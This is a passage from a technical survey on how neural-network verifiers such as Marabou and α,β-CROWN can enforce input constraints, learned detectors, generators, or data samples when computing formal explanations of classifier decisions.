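Marabou is a verifier that combines the simplex method with case splits. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a query as a set of variable bounds, linear constraints, piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLU, and over ten types of non-linear constraint. One function in Marabou's Python interface adds a linear inequality over any variables, so "every husband is married" takes one call, with coefficients 1 and −1 and a right-hand side of 0. Another function adds a disjunction, an "or" between sets of equations or inequalities.

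Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* uses that function on a network for images of handwritten digits. For each of the 784 pixels, it adds the disjunction "the pixel equals 0 or the pixel equals 1", so the solver can return only pure black-and-white images. The same few lines would force the variables of a one-hot encoding to be 0 or 1. According to the slides of a recent *Marabou Tutorial*, the online documentation is outdated, but a query is still an object that collects constraints.

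Marabou can also read queries in VNN-LIB, a shared file format for verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the format as the de facto standard and as a subset of linear arithmetic over real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the new version a formal grammar. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that makes every assertion in the file true, so a constraint can be added as another assertion. Assertions can compare any arithmetic expressions over the inputs and outputs and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". There is no "implies", but the rule that a husband must be married can be written as "husband = 0 or married = 1".

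Restricting an input to whole numbers is less convenient. The format has integer types, but the declared type must match the one in the model file, and networks usually use decimals. Requiring a yes-or-no feature to be exactly 0 or 1 therefore has to be done with an "or", as in the Marabou example.

A verifier that reads VNN-LIB files may still reject some of what the grammar allows. Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants of version 1.0, which had no formal syntax. The tool Vehicle generates verifier queries from a higher-level language. Its documentation page *Verifying a specification* warns that these queries often don't support "or", so one property may need many queries.

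### Putting the rule into the network

The verifier α,β-CROWN has the strictest input format of the tools discussed here and is one of the most powerful. It won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025. It uses *bound propagation*, which computes limits on each neuron's value over the whole input region and carries them through to the output. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the region and repeats the computation on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

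*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states that the verifier supports only boxes as input regions. This is a problem in control theory, where a proof that a robot is stable usually covers a curved region around its resting position. Checking the whole box around that region is likely to fail even when the proof is sound for the region. An ordinary sufficient explanation has the same difficulty with impossible inputs.

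They solve it by moving the restriction from the input to the output. "If x is in the region, then the property holds" means the same as "x is outside the region, or the property holds", and the verifier can check the second statement over the box. Gorji and Rubin's formula κ → φ does the same for logical classifiers.

To use this for the rule about years of work and age, we need a number that is 0 when an input obeys the rule and positive when it doesn't. First measure how far the input misses each half of the "or":

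> p = relu(x₁ − 10)
>
> q = relu(24 − x₂)

An input obeys the rule if p or q is 0. Neither can be negative, so this is the same as saying that the smaller of the two is 0. A network of relus can compute the smaller one:

> r = min(p, q) = p − relu(p − q)

If p is larger than q, the last term subtracts the difference and leaves q. Otherwise it subtracts nothing and leaves p.

| Years of work | Age | p | q | r | Allowed? |
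|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 12 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 12 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 2 | no |
| 15 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 | no |

We can attach these few neurons to the classifier as an additional output. A counterexample must now have r = 0 and be assigned a different class from the original. To rule out counterexamples, the verifier must prove that every input in the box has r > 0 or a positive *margin*, meaning that the original class still has the highest score. Li and colleagues list min among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports, so the version with relu is necessary only for verifiers that don't support min.

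One output can encode several rules as a sum with one term per rule. A linear rule such as h − m ≤ 0 adds relu(h − m), and an "or" with three parts adds the smallest of three numbers, one for each part. No term can be negative, so the sum is 0 exactly when the input obeys every rule.

How well this works depends on how tightly the verifier can bound r. For example, everyone aged 19 to 22 with 12 to 15 years of work breaks the rule, and their p and q both lie between 2 and 5. Simple interval arithmetic gives p − q a range of −3 to 3 and relu(p − q) a range of 0 to 3. The resulting lower bound on r is 2 − 3 = −1, which is too low to prove that all of these people break the rule.

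Bound propagation in α,β-CROWN keeps track of how the quantities depend on each other. When t lies between −3 and 3, relu(t) is never above the straight line 0.5t + 1.5. Substituting p − q for t gives:

> r ≥ p − 0.5(p − q) − 1.5 = 0.5p + 0.5q − 1.5 ≥ 0.5

The true minimum is 2, but 0.5 is enough to show that nobody in this group satisfies the rule, so the verifier can discard the group without checking the classifier's output. If a box contains both allowed and forbidden people, the verifier has to split it unless the margin is positive throughout the box, and a rule with a long boundary can require many splits.

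### Linear constraints in bound propagation

The method is restricted to boxes for speed, but it does not require them. *Input-Output Specification*, part of the documentation for the verification library ModelVerification.jl, lists polytopes among the input sets that the library's versions of CROWN accept. A polytope is a region enclosed by linear inequalities, so a rule like h − m ≤ 0 can be one of the inequalities that define the input region.

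*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added two ways of using linear constraints to α,β-CROWN. Relaxed clipping, the one that takes less computation, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every allowed input. In the three-feature network, fixing x₃ at 3 under the rule x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6 lowers the upper limit of x₂ from 4 to 3. With this smaller box, the verifier can prove that feature 3 is sufficient.

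Shrinking the box achieves nothing if the rule links two free features without narrowing the range of either. Suppose the rule is x₂ ≤ x₁ and all three features are free. Each can still take any value from 0 to 4, so the box stays the same, and the maximum over the box of the second neuron's input, x₂ − x₁ − x₃, is still 4.

The second method, complete clipping, uses the rule directly when it computes a limit. For every allowed input, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so adding a positive multiple of it can only raise the expression. An upper limit on the sum is therefore also an upper limit on the original expression. Adding it once gives:

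> (x₂ − x₁ − x₃) + (x₁ − x₂) = −x₃ ≤ 0

The second neuron is therefore always off, and every allowed input belongs to class 1. The sufficient explanation is the empty set, which relaxed clipping could not have found without splitting the box. For a single linear constraint, Zhou and colleagues prove that the best multiple gives the exact limit for a linear expression over the box, and they find that multiple by sorting a short list of candidates. With several constraints, they adjust one multiple at a time. A general-purpose linear solver, even when stopped after ten steps, took more than 880 times as long to reach similar accuracy.

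Most of the constraints in their experiments come from the search. For example, when the verifier splits on whether a neuron is on or off, each case implies a linear condition on the input. They note that the method can also use constraints from other sources, which would include rules about possible inputs.

The control tasks come closest to an explanation with a constraint, because the proof must cover only the part of a large box that lies within a curved region. For a drone moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. Only complete clipping solved a version with a larger region, in about 29 hours. On one set of competition problems, however, complete clipping was slower, taking 2,846 seconds instead of 1,581, even though it halved the number of pieces the verifier had to examine.

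A related approach changes how the verifier splits boxes. Verifiers normally cut a box along one feature at a time, which approximates a slanted boundary with a staircase of small boxes. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) lets the verifier cut along any linear combination of features. One such cut could follow the boundary x₂ = x₁ exactly.

### Half a husband and half a wife

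All of these inequalities assume that each category variable is 0 or 1. Verifiers that work with intervals let it take any value in between, which brings back impossible inputs even when the rules are correct. Kolárik and colleagues, for instance, describe their encoding for continuous features and leave out discrete ones.

Suppose a relationship can be husband, wife or not-in-family, with variables h, w and n that add up to 1. A network computes the score

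> |h − w| + n − 0.5

and predicts "approve" if the score is positive. It can compute |h − w| as relu(h − w) + relu(w − h). For each of the three real categories the score is 0.5, so the network approves everyone, and no feature needs to be in the explanation. But the values h = 0.5, w = 0.5 and n = 0 also add up to 1, and their score is −0.5. The verifier returns this half-husband, half-wife as a counterexample, and the explanation has to mention relationship.

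The rule h − m ≤ 0 does not exclude fractional values, because setting both h (husband) and m (married) to 0.5 satisfies it. There is also no reason to expect a trained network to behave sensibly at such values, since none of its training data contained them.

The longer explanation is still valid because the interval from 0 to 1 includes both 0 and 1, so a sound constraint remains sound after relaxation. However, an input with a fractional value for "husband" is useless as a contrastive explanation, because no person can have that value.

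Two encodings can allow the same whole-number settings but very different fractional ones. For example, we could replace the equation for the twelve months with 66 inequalities that each forbid one pair of months from being on together, plus one that requires at least one month to be on. Both versions allow exactly twelve whole-number settings, but if fractions are allowed, the pairwise version also lets every month be half on, which adds up to six months. The single equation is shorter, and it is also stricter because it excludes this setting.

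The solver can remove the fractional inputs altogether by splitting on the variable. If h = 1, then w and n must be 0 and the score is 0.5. If h = 0, the score is w + n − 0.5, which is again 0.5. One split eliminates the counterexample, even though w and n can still be fractions when h = 0. Mixed-integer solvers do this automatically, and Marabou does it when the query contains the disjunction "0 or 1".

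If a verifier accepts only boxes, the output r can also enforce whole numbers. The constraint "h is at most 0, or h is at least 1" has the same form as the rule about work and age, and for h between 0 and 1 it gives r = min(h, 1 − h). The verifier then has to keep splitting until it has separated the neighbourhoods of 0 and 1 from the values in between. Alternatively, the user can run one query per combination of categories. This is practical for a few features, but leaving education, occupation and working hours free in the census example would take 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 queries.

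### Which completions recent explainers check

Verifiers can handle constraints between features in these ways, but recent tools for explaining neural networks rarely use such constraints. Most let each free feature vary within a distance ε of its original value, so their guarantee covers a ball around the input.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+. Its formal definition allows a choice of distance measures, including Euclidean distance, but the algorithm as printed limits each free feature separately, so the allowed inputs form a box whichever measure the user chooses. If the data have known limits, such as 0 and 1 for a pixel, the algorithm also keeps each free feature within them. It includes no constraints between features.

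Adding an input constraint to VeriX+ would be simple in principle. VeriX+ collects its input conditions in a formula and passes them to a verifier, so the constraint could be another condition, as long as the verifier accepts it. VeriX+ also tries to free features in batches to save time. This would still work, because adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, with or without a constraint.

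*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also uses a ball. Its tool, FaVeX, speeds up the search by reusing parts of earlier proofs, and it labels a feature "unknown" if the verifier runs out of time on it. One example uses a network trained on breast cancer data, with nine features and ε = 0.6. The third feature is 0.2 and the tool leaves it free, so by the paper's definition it can range from −0.4 to 0.8. The original dataset records this feature as a whole-number score from 1 to 10, apparently divided by ten here, so the range includes a score of −4 and leaves out the valid scores of 9 and 10.

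A ball therefore neither contains all realistic inputs nor excludes all unrealistic ones, and this is true of images too. A photograph of a cat shifted one pixel to the left is still an ordinary photograph, but pixels along the cat's outline may change from black to white, which puts the new image far outside a small ball. Adding a faint checkerboard to the original gives an image that is inside the ball, though no camera would produce it. No radius works for yes-or-no features. If ε is below 1, the ball contains fractional values for the other categories but never a complete change to one of them, and if ε = 1, it contains every combination, including the separated husband.

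*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) defines explanations for any region around the input, which could in theory be one that a constraint describes. In practice it uses a ball, and an intermediate step also limits how many features may change at once. The method frees many features together by adding up the most that each could contribute to changing the prediction. It calculates each contribution using only the highest and lowest values the feature takes in the region. The rule h − m ≤ 0 would not change these contributions, because both variables could still range from 0 to 1. FAME also replaces the network's exact output with bounds, which, like relaxing the input, keeps explanations valid but can make them longer.

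*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which fixes the features outside the explanation and lets those inside it vary by up to ε, the reverse of a sufficient explanation. ViTaX guarantees that changing even these sensitive features by up to ε cannot make the network prefer a particular class, such as "60 kph" for a stop sign. The region is still a ball, and the pixels in the explanation can vary independently within it.

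*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions that accommodate constraints more easily. It studies neural additive models, which sum the outputs of several small networks that each take only a few features as input. A completion must lie within both a ball and the model's input domain, which can be any subset of the feature space, so a constraint could define the domain.

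Their faster method would lose much of that constraint, because it analyses each small network separately and lets each choose its own values for the free features. In their example, one network reads features 1 and 2 and another reads features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed at 1, and feature 2 is free:

| Feature 2 | First network | Second network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
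| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 for the first, 1 for the second | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The total is positive for both real values of feature 2, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. The faster method rejects them because of the last row, in which feature 2 is both 0 and 1. As in the half-husband example, any explanation that passes this stricter test is valid, but it may contain more features than necessary. Refaeli and colleagues accept the extra features in exchange for speed, and report that their explanations are still often much smaller than those from the usual method of deleting one feature at a time.

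## Learned models of the data as constraints

The rules in earlier sections describe columns in a table, such as marital status or years of work. An image reaches a classifier as pixels, a recording as thousands of pressure readings per second and a text as a string of words, and nobody has a list of rules that separates realistic inputs of these kinds from unrealistic ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign in front of a self-driving car. A rule that recognised the sign would have to cover every position, shape and angle at the level of pixels, and anyone who could write such a rule could use it instead of machine learning.

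Realistic images are a tiny part of the feature space. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, almost all of which would look like static.

This realistic part is the data manifold mentioned earlier. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions, lying inside a larger space. For example, photographs of a turning head form a curve in pixel space, because one number, the angle, determines thousands of pixel values. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes the manifold of images as much smaller than the pixel space. A generative model represents each image on the manifold by a point in a *latent space*, a space of short numerical codes. The manifold is an idealisation, because camera noise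 moves real photographs slightly off any such surface.

Linear inequalities cannot allow every realistic image while excluding every impossible one. The region they define contains every point between any two of its members, so if it allows two pictures, it also allows their average. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, average two pictures of a head turned in opposite directions, pixel by pixel, and get a nonsensical double exposure. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to replace explicit constraints, either by judging whether completions of a partial input are realistic or by generating realistic completions.

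### A detector that judges completions

Amir and colleagues use a *detector* π, a second model with π(x) = 1 if it classifies x as realistic and 0 otherwise. The detector replaces κ in the definitions of constrained explanations, and the earlier theorems still hold as long as π(v) = 1. If π(x) = 0 for their earlier example of a digit completed with part of a cat, the solver can no longer use that image as a counterexample.

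Amir and colleagues study the theory of such queries, including how much harder a neural detector makes them, and report no experiments. Xie and colleagues had already built most of the machinery for a different purpose, checking general properties of networks. Their detector is an *autoencoder*, a network g that squeezes an input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on real images, it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly. The detector accepts x if the largest difference between x and g(x) at any pixel is at most a threshold ε. This suits a verifier, because each pixel adds only two linear inequalities:

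> xᵢ − gᵢ(x) ≤ ε
>
> gᵢ(x) − xᵢ ≤ ε

The verifier also has to reason about two networks that receive the same input. Marabou could not do this at the time, so Xie and colleagues extended its input language and added some bookkeeping, but left its core largely unchanged.

One property they checked was that a classifier is confident about every image that resembles its training data. They used digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels and German traffic signs at 16 × 16, and the classifier and the autoencoder each had a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The verifier found a counterexample in all 2,000 checks. When they removed the autoencoder from the query for digits, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to the original data. With the autoencoder, the two counterexamples they print look like digits. These are clearly different from the noise, but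 two selected images are weak evidence that the method works in general.

Such a check becomes a test of an explanation if we fix the pixels in S at their values in v and ask for a different output. Each query has fewer free variables, but deletion needs 196 queries for a single 14 × 14 image.

### Where to put the threshold

An example with two pixels shows how much explanations can depend on ε. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, and the two pixels of a real image never differ by more than 20. The autoencoder stores their average and outputs it for both, so its error is half their difference. A classifier calls an image "bright" if its pixels add up to at least 155. We want to explain why it calls the images (90, 90) and (80, 80) bright.

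| Threshold ε | Largest difference accepted | Explanation for (90, 90) | Explanation for (80, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | either pixel alone | either pixel alone |
| 10 | 20 | either pixel alone | both pixels |
| 15 | 30 | both pixels | both pixels |

A threshold of 10 accepts exactly the real images, so the middle row is correct. With a threshold of 15, the detector also accepts (90, 62), which is not a real image. Its pixels add up to only 152, so the explanation for (90, 90) needs a second pixel to rule out that image. With a threshold of 2, the detector rejects (80, 65), which is real and not bright, so the solver never checks it and returns a false explanation for (80, 80).

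In practice, no threshold is likely to match the real images exactly. Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.14. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an image fails even the loosest of these tests when the autoencoder's reconstruction of a single pixel is off by 0.15. An autoencoder that compresses 196 pixels into ten neurons probably makes at least one error that large in many genuine digits.

False acceptances are also hard to avoid. A detector's accuracy on test images is weak evidence about them, because a single wrongly accepted image for which the classifier gives a different output can add a pixel to the explanation.

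People can see the detector's false acceptances, because whenever the solver keeps a feature, it has a counterexample image that justifies keeping it, and a person who looks at the image may notice that it is noise. When the solver drops a feature because the detector rejected a genuine image, it provides no counterexample to inspect.

The two networks may also have the same gaps. If a rare breed of cat is missing from both training sets, the classifier may mislabel the breed and the detector may reject it. The solver then excludes the photograph that would refute the explanation. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the classifier, and preferably with a different architecture. They suggest that companies could share detectors in public repositories, or regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide them. Amir and colleagues accept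 that a practical detector only approximates the intended set of inputs and gives only a partial guarantee.

### A generator that supplies completions

The other approach replaces the search over images with a search over codes. A *generator* G is a network that turns a code z into an image G(z). To test S, the solver looks for a code such that:

> |Gᵢ(z) − vᵢ| ≤ τ for every feature i in S, and f(G(z)) ≠ f(v).

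Here τ is a tolerance. If no code meets both conditions, S passes. The generator feeds its output into the classifier, so the two form one network, and the codes can range over a box. The requirement to match v on S becomes a condition on the generator's output. For a verifier that accepts only boxes, an extra output can measure how far G(z) is from v on S, as in the encoding of rules for α,β-CROWN.

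Setting τ to 0 can produce an explanation that has no completions, even though 0 is the natural choice when a completion is supposed to agree with v exactly. Suppose the generator has learned from clean scans and always leaves the top-left pixel black, but a real scan of a 7 has a speck of dust that makes this pixel white. No code can reproduce the white pixel, so the set that contains only this pixel has no completions and passes the test for "7", just as it would for "3". If deletion tries the top-left pixel last, that pixel becomes the entire explanation for "7".

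This problem arose earlier when the explained input violated its own constraint, but with generators it is the normal case. A code of ten numbers can rarely reproduce hundreds of pixels exactly, so for most real images every large S passes the test only because it has no completion. A simple safeguard is to first use the solver to check whether any code matches v on S, regardless of the classifier's output. If none does, passing the test is uninformative.

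### What the tolerance costs

A positive tolerance lets the generator match real images approximately, but it also lets the "fixed" features move. In the two-pixel example, suppose the generator turns the number z into the image (z, z). The correct explanation for the bright image (80, 80) is both pixels, but no value of τ gives this answer. If τ is 2.5 or less, every matching code is at least 77.5, so every completion is bright and either pixel alone passes as an explanation. But fixing the first pixel at 80 does not guarantee a bright image, because the real image (80, 65), which the generator cannot produce, is not bright. If τ is 5, the code 75 matches both pixels within the tolerance, and (75, 75) is not bright, so even fixing both pixels is not enough and the image has no explanation.

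The trouble is that one number has to cover two different kinds of error. We can separate them by letting the completion x differ from the generated image while it still agrees with v exactly on S. The solver then looks for a code z and an input x such that:

> x agrees with v on S, |xᵢ − Gᵢ(z)| ≤ β for every feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

In the example, β = 10 allows exactly the images whose pixels differ by at most 20, and the query gives the correct explanations for both (80, 80) and (90, 90). In general, the constraint is sound if every real input lies within β of a generated one. However, the solver has to search over pixels as well as codes, and the constraint now treats any generated image with faint static added as realistic. That static may change the classifier's output and lengthen the explanation.

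Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator that takes an image and a code and returns the same scene with a change such as more fog. They cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that addresses how large β must be for such generators. If training goes well enough, then with high probability a real pair of clear and foggy images has a code of limited size whose output is within β of the foggy one. The theorem does not make the constraint sound, because it allows exceptions, and Wu and colleagues note that its assumptions may fail in practice.

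A small β does not help if the generator misses a whole type of image. Suppose a generator of handwritten digits never produces a 1 with a long upstroke, and the classifier classifies such a 1 as a 7. The solver might then accept a few pixels of the vertical stroke as a sufficient explanation for "1", although some real 1s contain the same pixels and are classified as 7. The solver's output does not reveal this omission, just as it does not reveal a false rejection by a detector.

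Geometry also keeps generators from matching the data exactly. A neural network generator is normally continuous, meaning that small changes to the code make small changes to the image. Its codes usually come from a single connected region, so its images form one connected region too. But real data often fall into separate groups. For example, no series of genuine signs leads gradually from a stop sign to a speed-limit sign. A generator of this kind must therefore either produce some in-between images that are not genuine signs or leave out one of the two signs.

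### What researchers have verified with generators

The verification work began with much smaller sets of codes than an explanation requires. Mirman and colleagues checked every image along a single line segment in latent space, such as images of a head turning from one side to the other. Their decoder, the part of an autoencoder that turns codes into images, had 74,128 neurons and produced 64 × 64 pixel images of faces. A second network detected 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young".

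Mirman and colleagues first tried methods that enclose the generated images in a convex region, which contains every point between its members. These methods proved nothing, because the region included images like the double exposure. They then followed the bent path through the network as a chain of short segments, and replaced some groups of segments with boxes to save memory. For one turning head, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole path. For another face, they added a moustache and proved the same for 30 attributes. "No beard" was not one of them, but they showed that between 83.522% and 83.528% of the codes on that segment gave the right answer.

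*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) credits Toledo and colleagues with the first method for focusing verification on meaningful regions of the input space. Xie and colleagues followed in 2022 with their autoencoder. Image generators often end in a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, but many verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues addressed this problem, also in 2022, by enclosing the curve between straight lines and tightening them only where the verifier has found a false counterexample.

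It certified small classifiers against small changes, but the results deteriorated quickly as the permitted range of codes grew. Wu and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change and gave the verifier 20 minutes per image:

| Change to the image | Certified at range 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
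| Fog (CIFAR10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image may lack a certificate because it has a real counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. Wu and colleagues propose that people inspect the counterexamples to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) removes the problem of images that have no code by using a *flow*, a generator that can run in both directions and so gives every possible image exactly one code. A typical layer leaves some of the numbers unchanged and adds to the others an amount that it computes from the unchanged ones. Subtracting the same amount reverses the layer.

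A flow can also produce static, so the constraint has to limit which latent codes are allowed. The researchers allow only codes in a diamond-shaped region around the centre of the latent space, sized to hold a given share of the probability. The flow stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable codes correspond to the most probable images. Le Lan and Dinh's warning that a recoding can change which inputs have the highest density therefore does not affect this step, though it still applies to the original choice of pixels as the representation.

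In their tests on digits, the region held only the 1% of images that were most typical under the flow. The counterexamples looked like digits, but an explanation based on this region would ignore the other 99%, which are also possible under the flow. The original image v would usually fall outside the region too. Abu Zaid and colleagues also trained a separate flow for each digit. This works for a property such as "the classifier is confident about 7s", but an explanation of why an image is a 7 needs completions that could be other digits.

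Computing time is another limit. The images had 10 × 10 pixels, and the researchers proved their property only for part of the 1% region. As they enlarged that part, Marabou reached the 200-second time limit on a case that another verifier, ERAN, proved in 20 milliseconds. ERAN was faster because it computes only approximate bounds, but it cannot return a counterexample when a proof fails.

Generators have since become a standard test for verifiers. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The generator has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and they vary only within small ranges in each query. An explanation would need much wider ranges, because a free pixel must be able to take any realistic value.

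None of these experiments computes a sufficient explanation, and no published experiment appears to do so at scale with a learned detector or generator. Recent tools for explaining neural networks, including those of Bassan and colleagues, De Palma and Urban, and Boumazouza and colleagues, still take their completions from a region around the original input. It is therefore not known how much a learned constraint would shorten explanations of images, or how many of the shorter explanations would be false.

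### Explanations in a network's internal features

Some researchers state explanations in terms of a network's internal features instead of pixels. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026) study ProtoPNet, a type of network that compares patches of an image with *prototypes*, which are internal representations of patches from training images. ProtoPNet scores each prototype by its best match in the image, then adds up the scores for each class using that class's weights.

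Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network does not produce names for the prototypes, so the names are only for the reader's convenience.

| | Emperor beak | Neck patch | Black back | Royal beak | Yellow crests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "emperor" | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for "royal" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Scores of image A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
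| Scores of image B | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

For image A, "emperor" gets 47 points and "royal" gets 115. ProtoPNet explains the result by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. If it shows only one, the explanation is that the image contains a royal beak with a score of 8, and that no other prototype scores higher. Image B also fits this explanation, but there "emperor" gets 137 points and "royal" gets 115.

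A *latent explanation* adds enough of these scores to guarantee the output. For image A, two are enough. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and no other score is above 3, the worst case for "royal" is a score of 3 each for the emperor beak and the black back, and 0 for the yellow crests. "Royal" still wins by 95 to 81. Image B no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch scores 7.

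The guarantee covers every image in the feature space whose internal features meet the condition, including images of static. It does not depend on a model of the data, so no detector or generator can make it false. But impossible inputs can still lengthen the explanation. The method also adds another kind of impossible input, because it checks ranges of scores without checking whether any image could produce a particular combination.

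One of the methods in the paper uses the triangle inequality to exclude some of these combinations. If the representation of a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 6 from the neck patch prototype, then the representation must be at a distance between 5 and 7 from the neck patch prototype. This constraint is sound because it follows from the definition of distance, so no real image can violate it.

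The explanations can still be very large. The table compares two methods on four sets of images. The first adds the highest-scoring prototypes one by one until the output is certain. The second uses the geometric rule and counts patch-prototype pairs.

| Dataset | Prototypes needed, average | Pairs needed, correct predictions | Pairs needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 41.4 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
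| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

For wrong predictions on the bird photographs, the explanation always contained every possible pair. Soria and colleagues conclude that most of ProtoPNet's usual ten-prototype explanations do not justify its predictions. They admit that an explanation with thousands of parts is of little use to a person. Its length may still be informative. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the length of VeriX+'s pixel explanations helps to identify both wrong predictions and out-of-distribution inputs.

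In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal space and erase it by removing that direction from an image's representation. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts they erase. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone is sufficient.

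This guarantee covers far fewer inputs than that of Soria and colleagues. With n concepts, it covers at most 2ⁿ altered versions of one image's internal representation, and no other picture of a harbour. Some of the altered versions may not correspond to any possible image. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction that already matches the original. Under this assumption, they can erase every concept outside the set at once and run the network once. They present experimental evidence for the assumption but no proof, so an explanation can pass this check even though erasing only some of those concepts would change the prediction.

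## Samples and probabilities in place of a constraint

A detector or generator trained on real images is a guess about which other images are realistic. One way to avoid the guess is to count only recorded inputs as completions. The record, or *sample*, is a list of inputs with the classifier's output for each. It may be the training data, or inputs that someone has run through the classifier for this purpose. A set of features S suffices on a sample T if:

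> for all x in T, if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

A *sample-based explanation* is a set of features that passes this test but fails it if any feature is removed. Cooper and Amgoud point out that such an explanation is a constrained explanation under the artificial constraint that only the inputs in the dataset are possible. Any stricter constraint would forbid an input that has already occurred.

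### Six rows instead of sixteen inputs

In Cooper and Amgoud's earlier example, where the classifier checks for features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4, the dataset has six of the sixteen possible inputs:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Output | Differs from row 5 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
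| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

To explain row 5, we need a set of features that rules out the three rows with output 0, so it must share a feature with each set in the last column. The minimal such sets are {1} and {3, 4}. Both pass the test on the sample, but only {3, 4} suffices in the full feature space, where {1} also needs feature 2.

Contrastive explanations are safer. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) notes that if two rows have different outputs, then changing one row's differing features to match the other row changes the output. A smaller change might also work, but the sample always contains a row showing that this one does.

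The main advantage of using a sample is speed. With m rows and n features, one test takes at most about m × n comparisons, and deletion runs n tests, so finding an explanation takes on the order of m × n² steps. For 10,000 rows and 20 features, that is four million steps, which take well under a second on a laptop. The method needs no solver and uses only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be a black box.

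Deletion may still return a longer explanation than necessary. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give a nine-row example in which the method from *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) returns four features, though three are enough. Their own method first tries the features that rule out the most rows with other outputs, and gives a smaller bonus to features that many rows with the same output share. Its explanations averaged 2.48 features, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible.

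### The mouse, the eagle and the platypus

Sample-based explanations can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that decides whether an animal is a mammal. The explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. If the sample has no platypus, both explanations are consistent with the sample. But a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs, so the explanations imply opposite outputs for it, and one of them must be false.

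Explanations are *coherent* if this never happens. Ordinary sufficient explanations are always coherent, because if an input matched two of them with different outputs, the classifier would have to give that input both outputs. Constrained explanations are coherent for every input the constraint allows, while sample-based ones are coherent only within the sample.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method working from samples can always give every input an explanation, leave out all removable features and stay coherent. Three rows are enough to show it:

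| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
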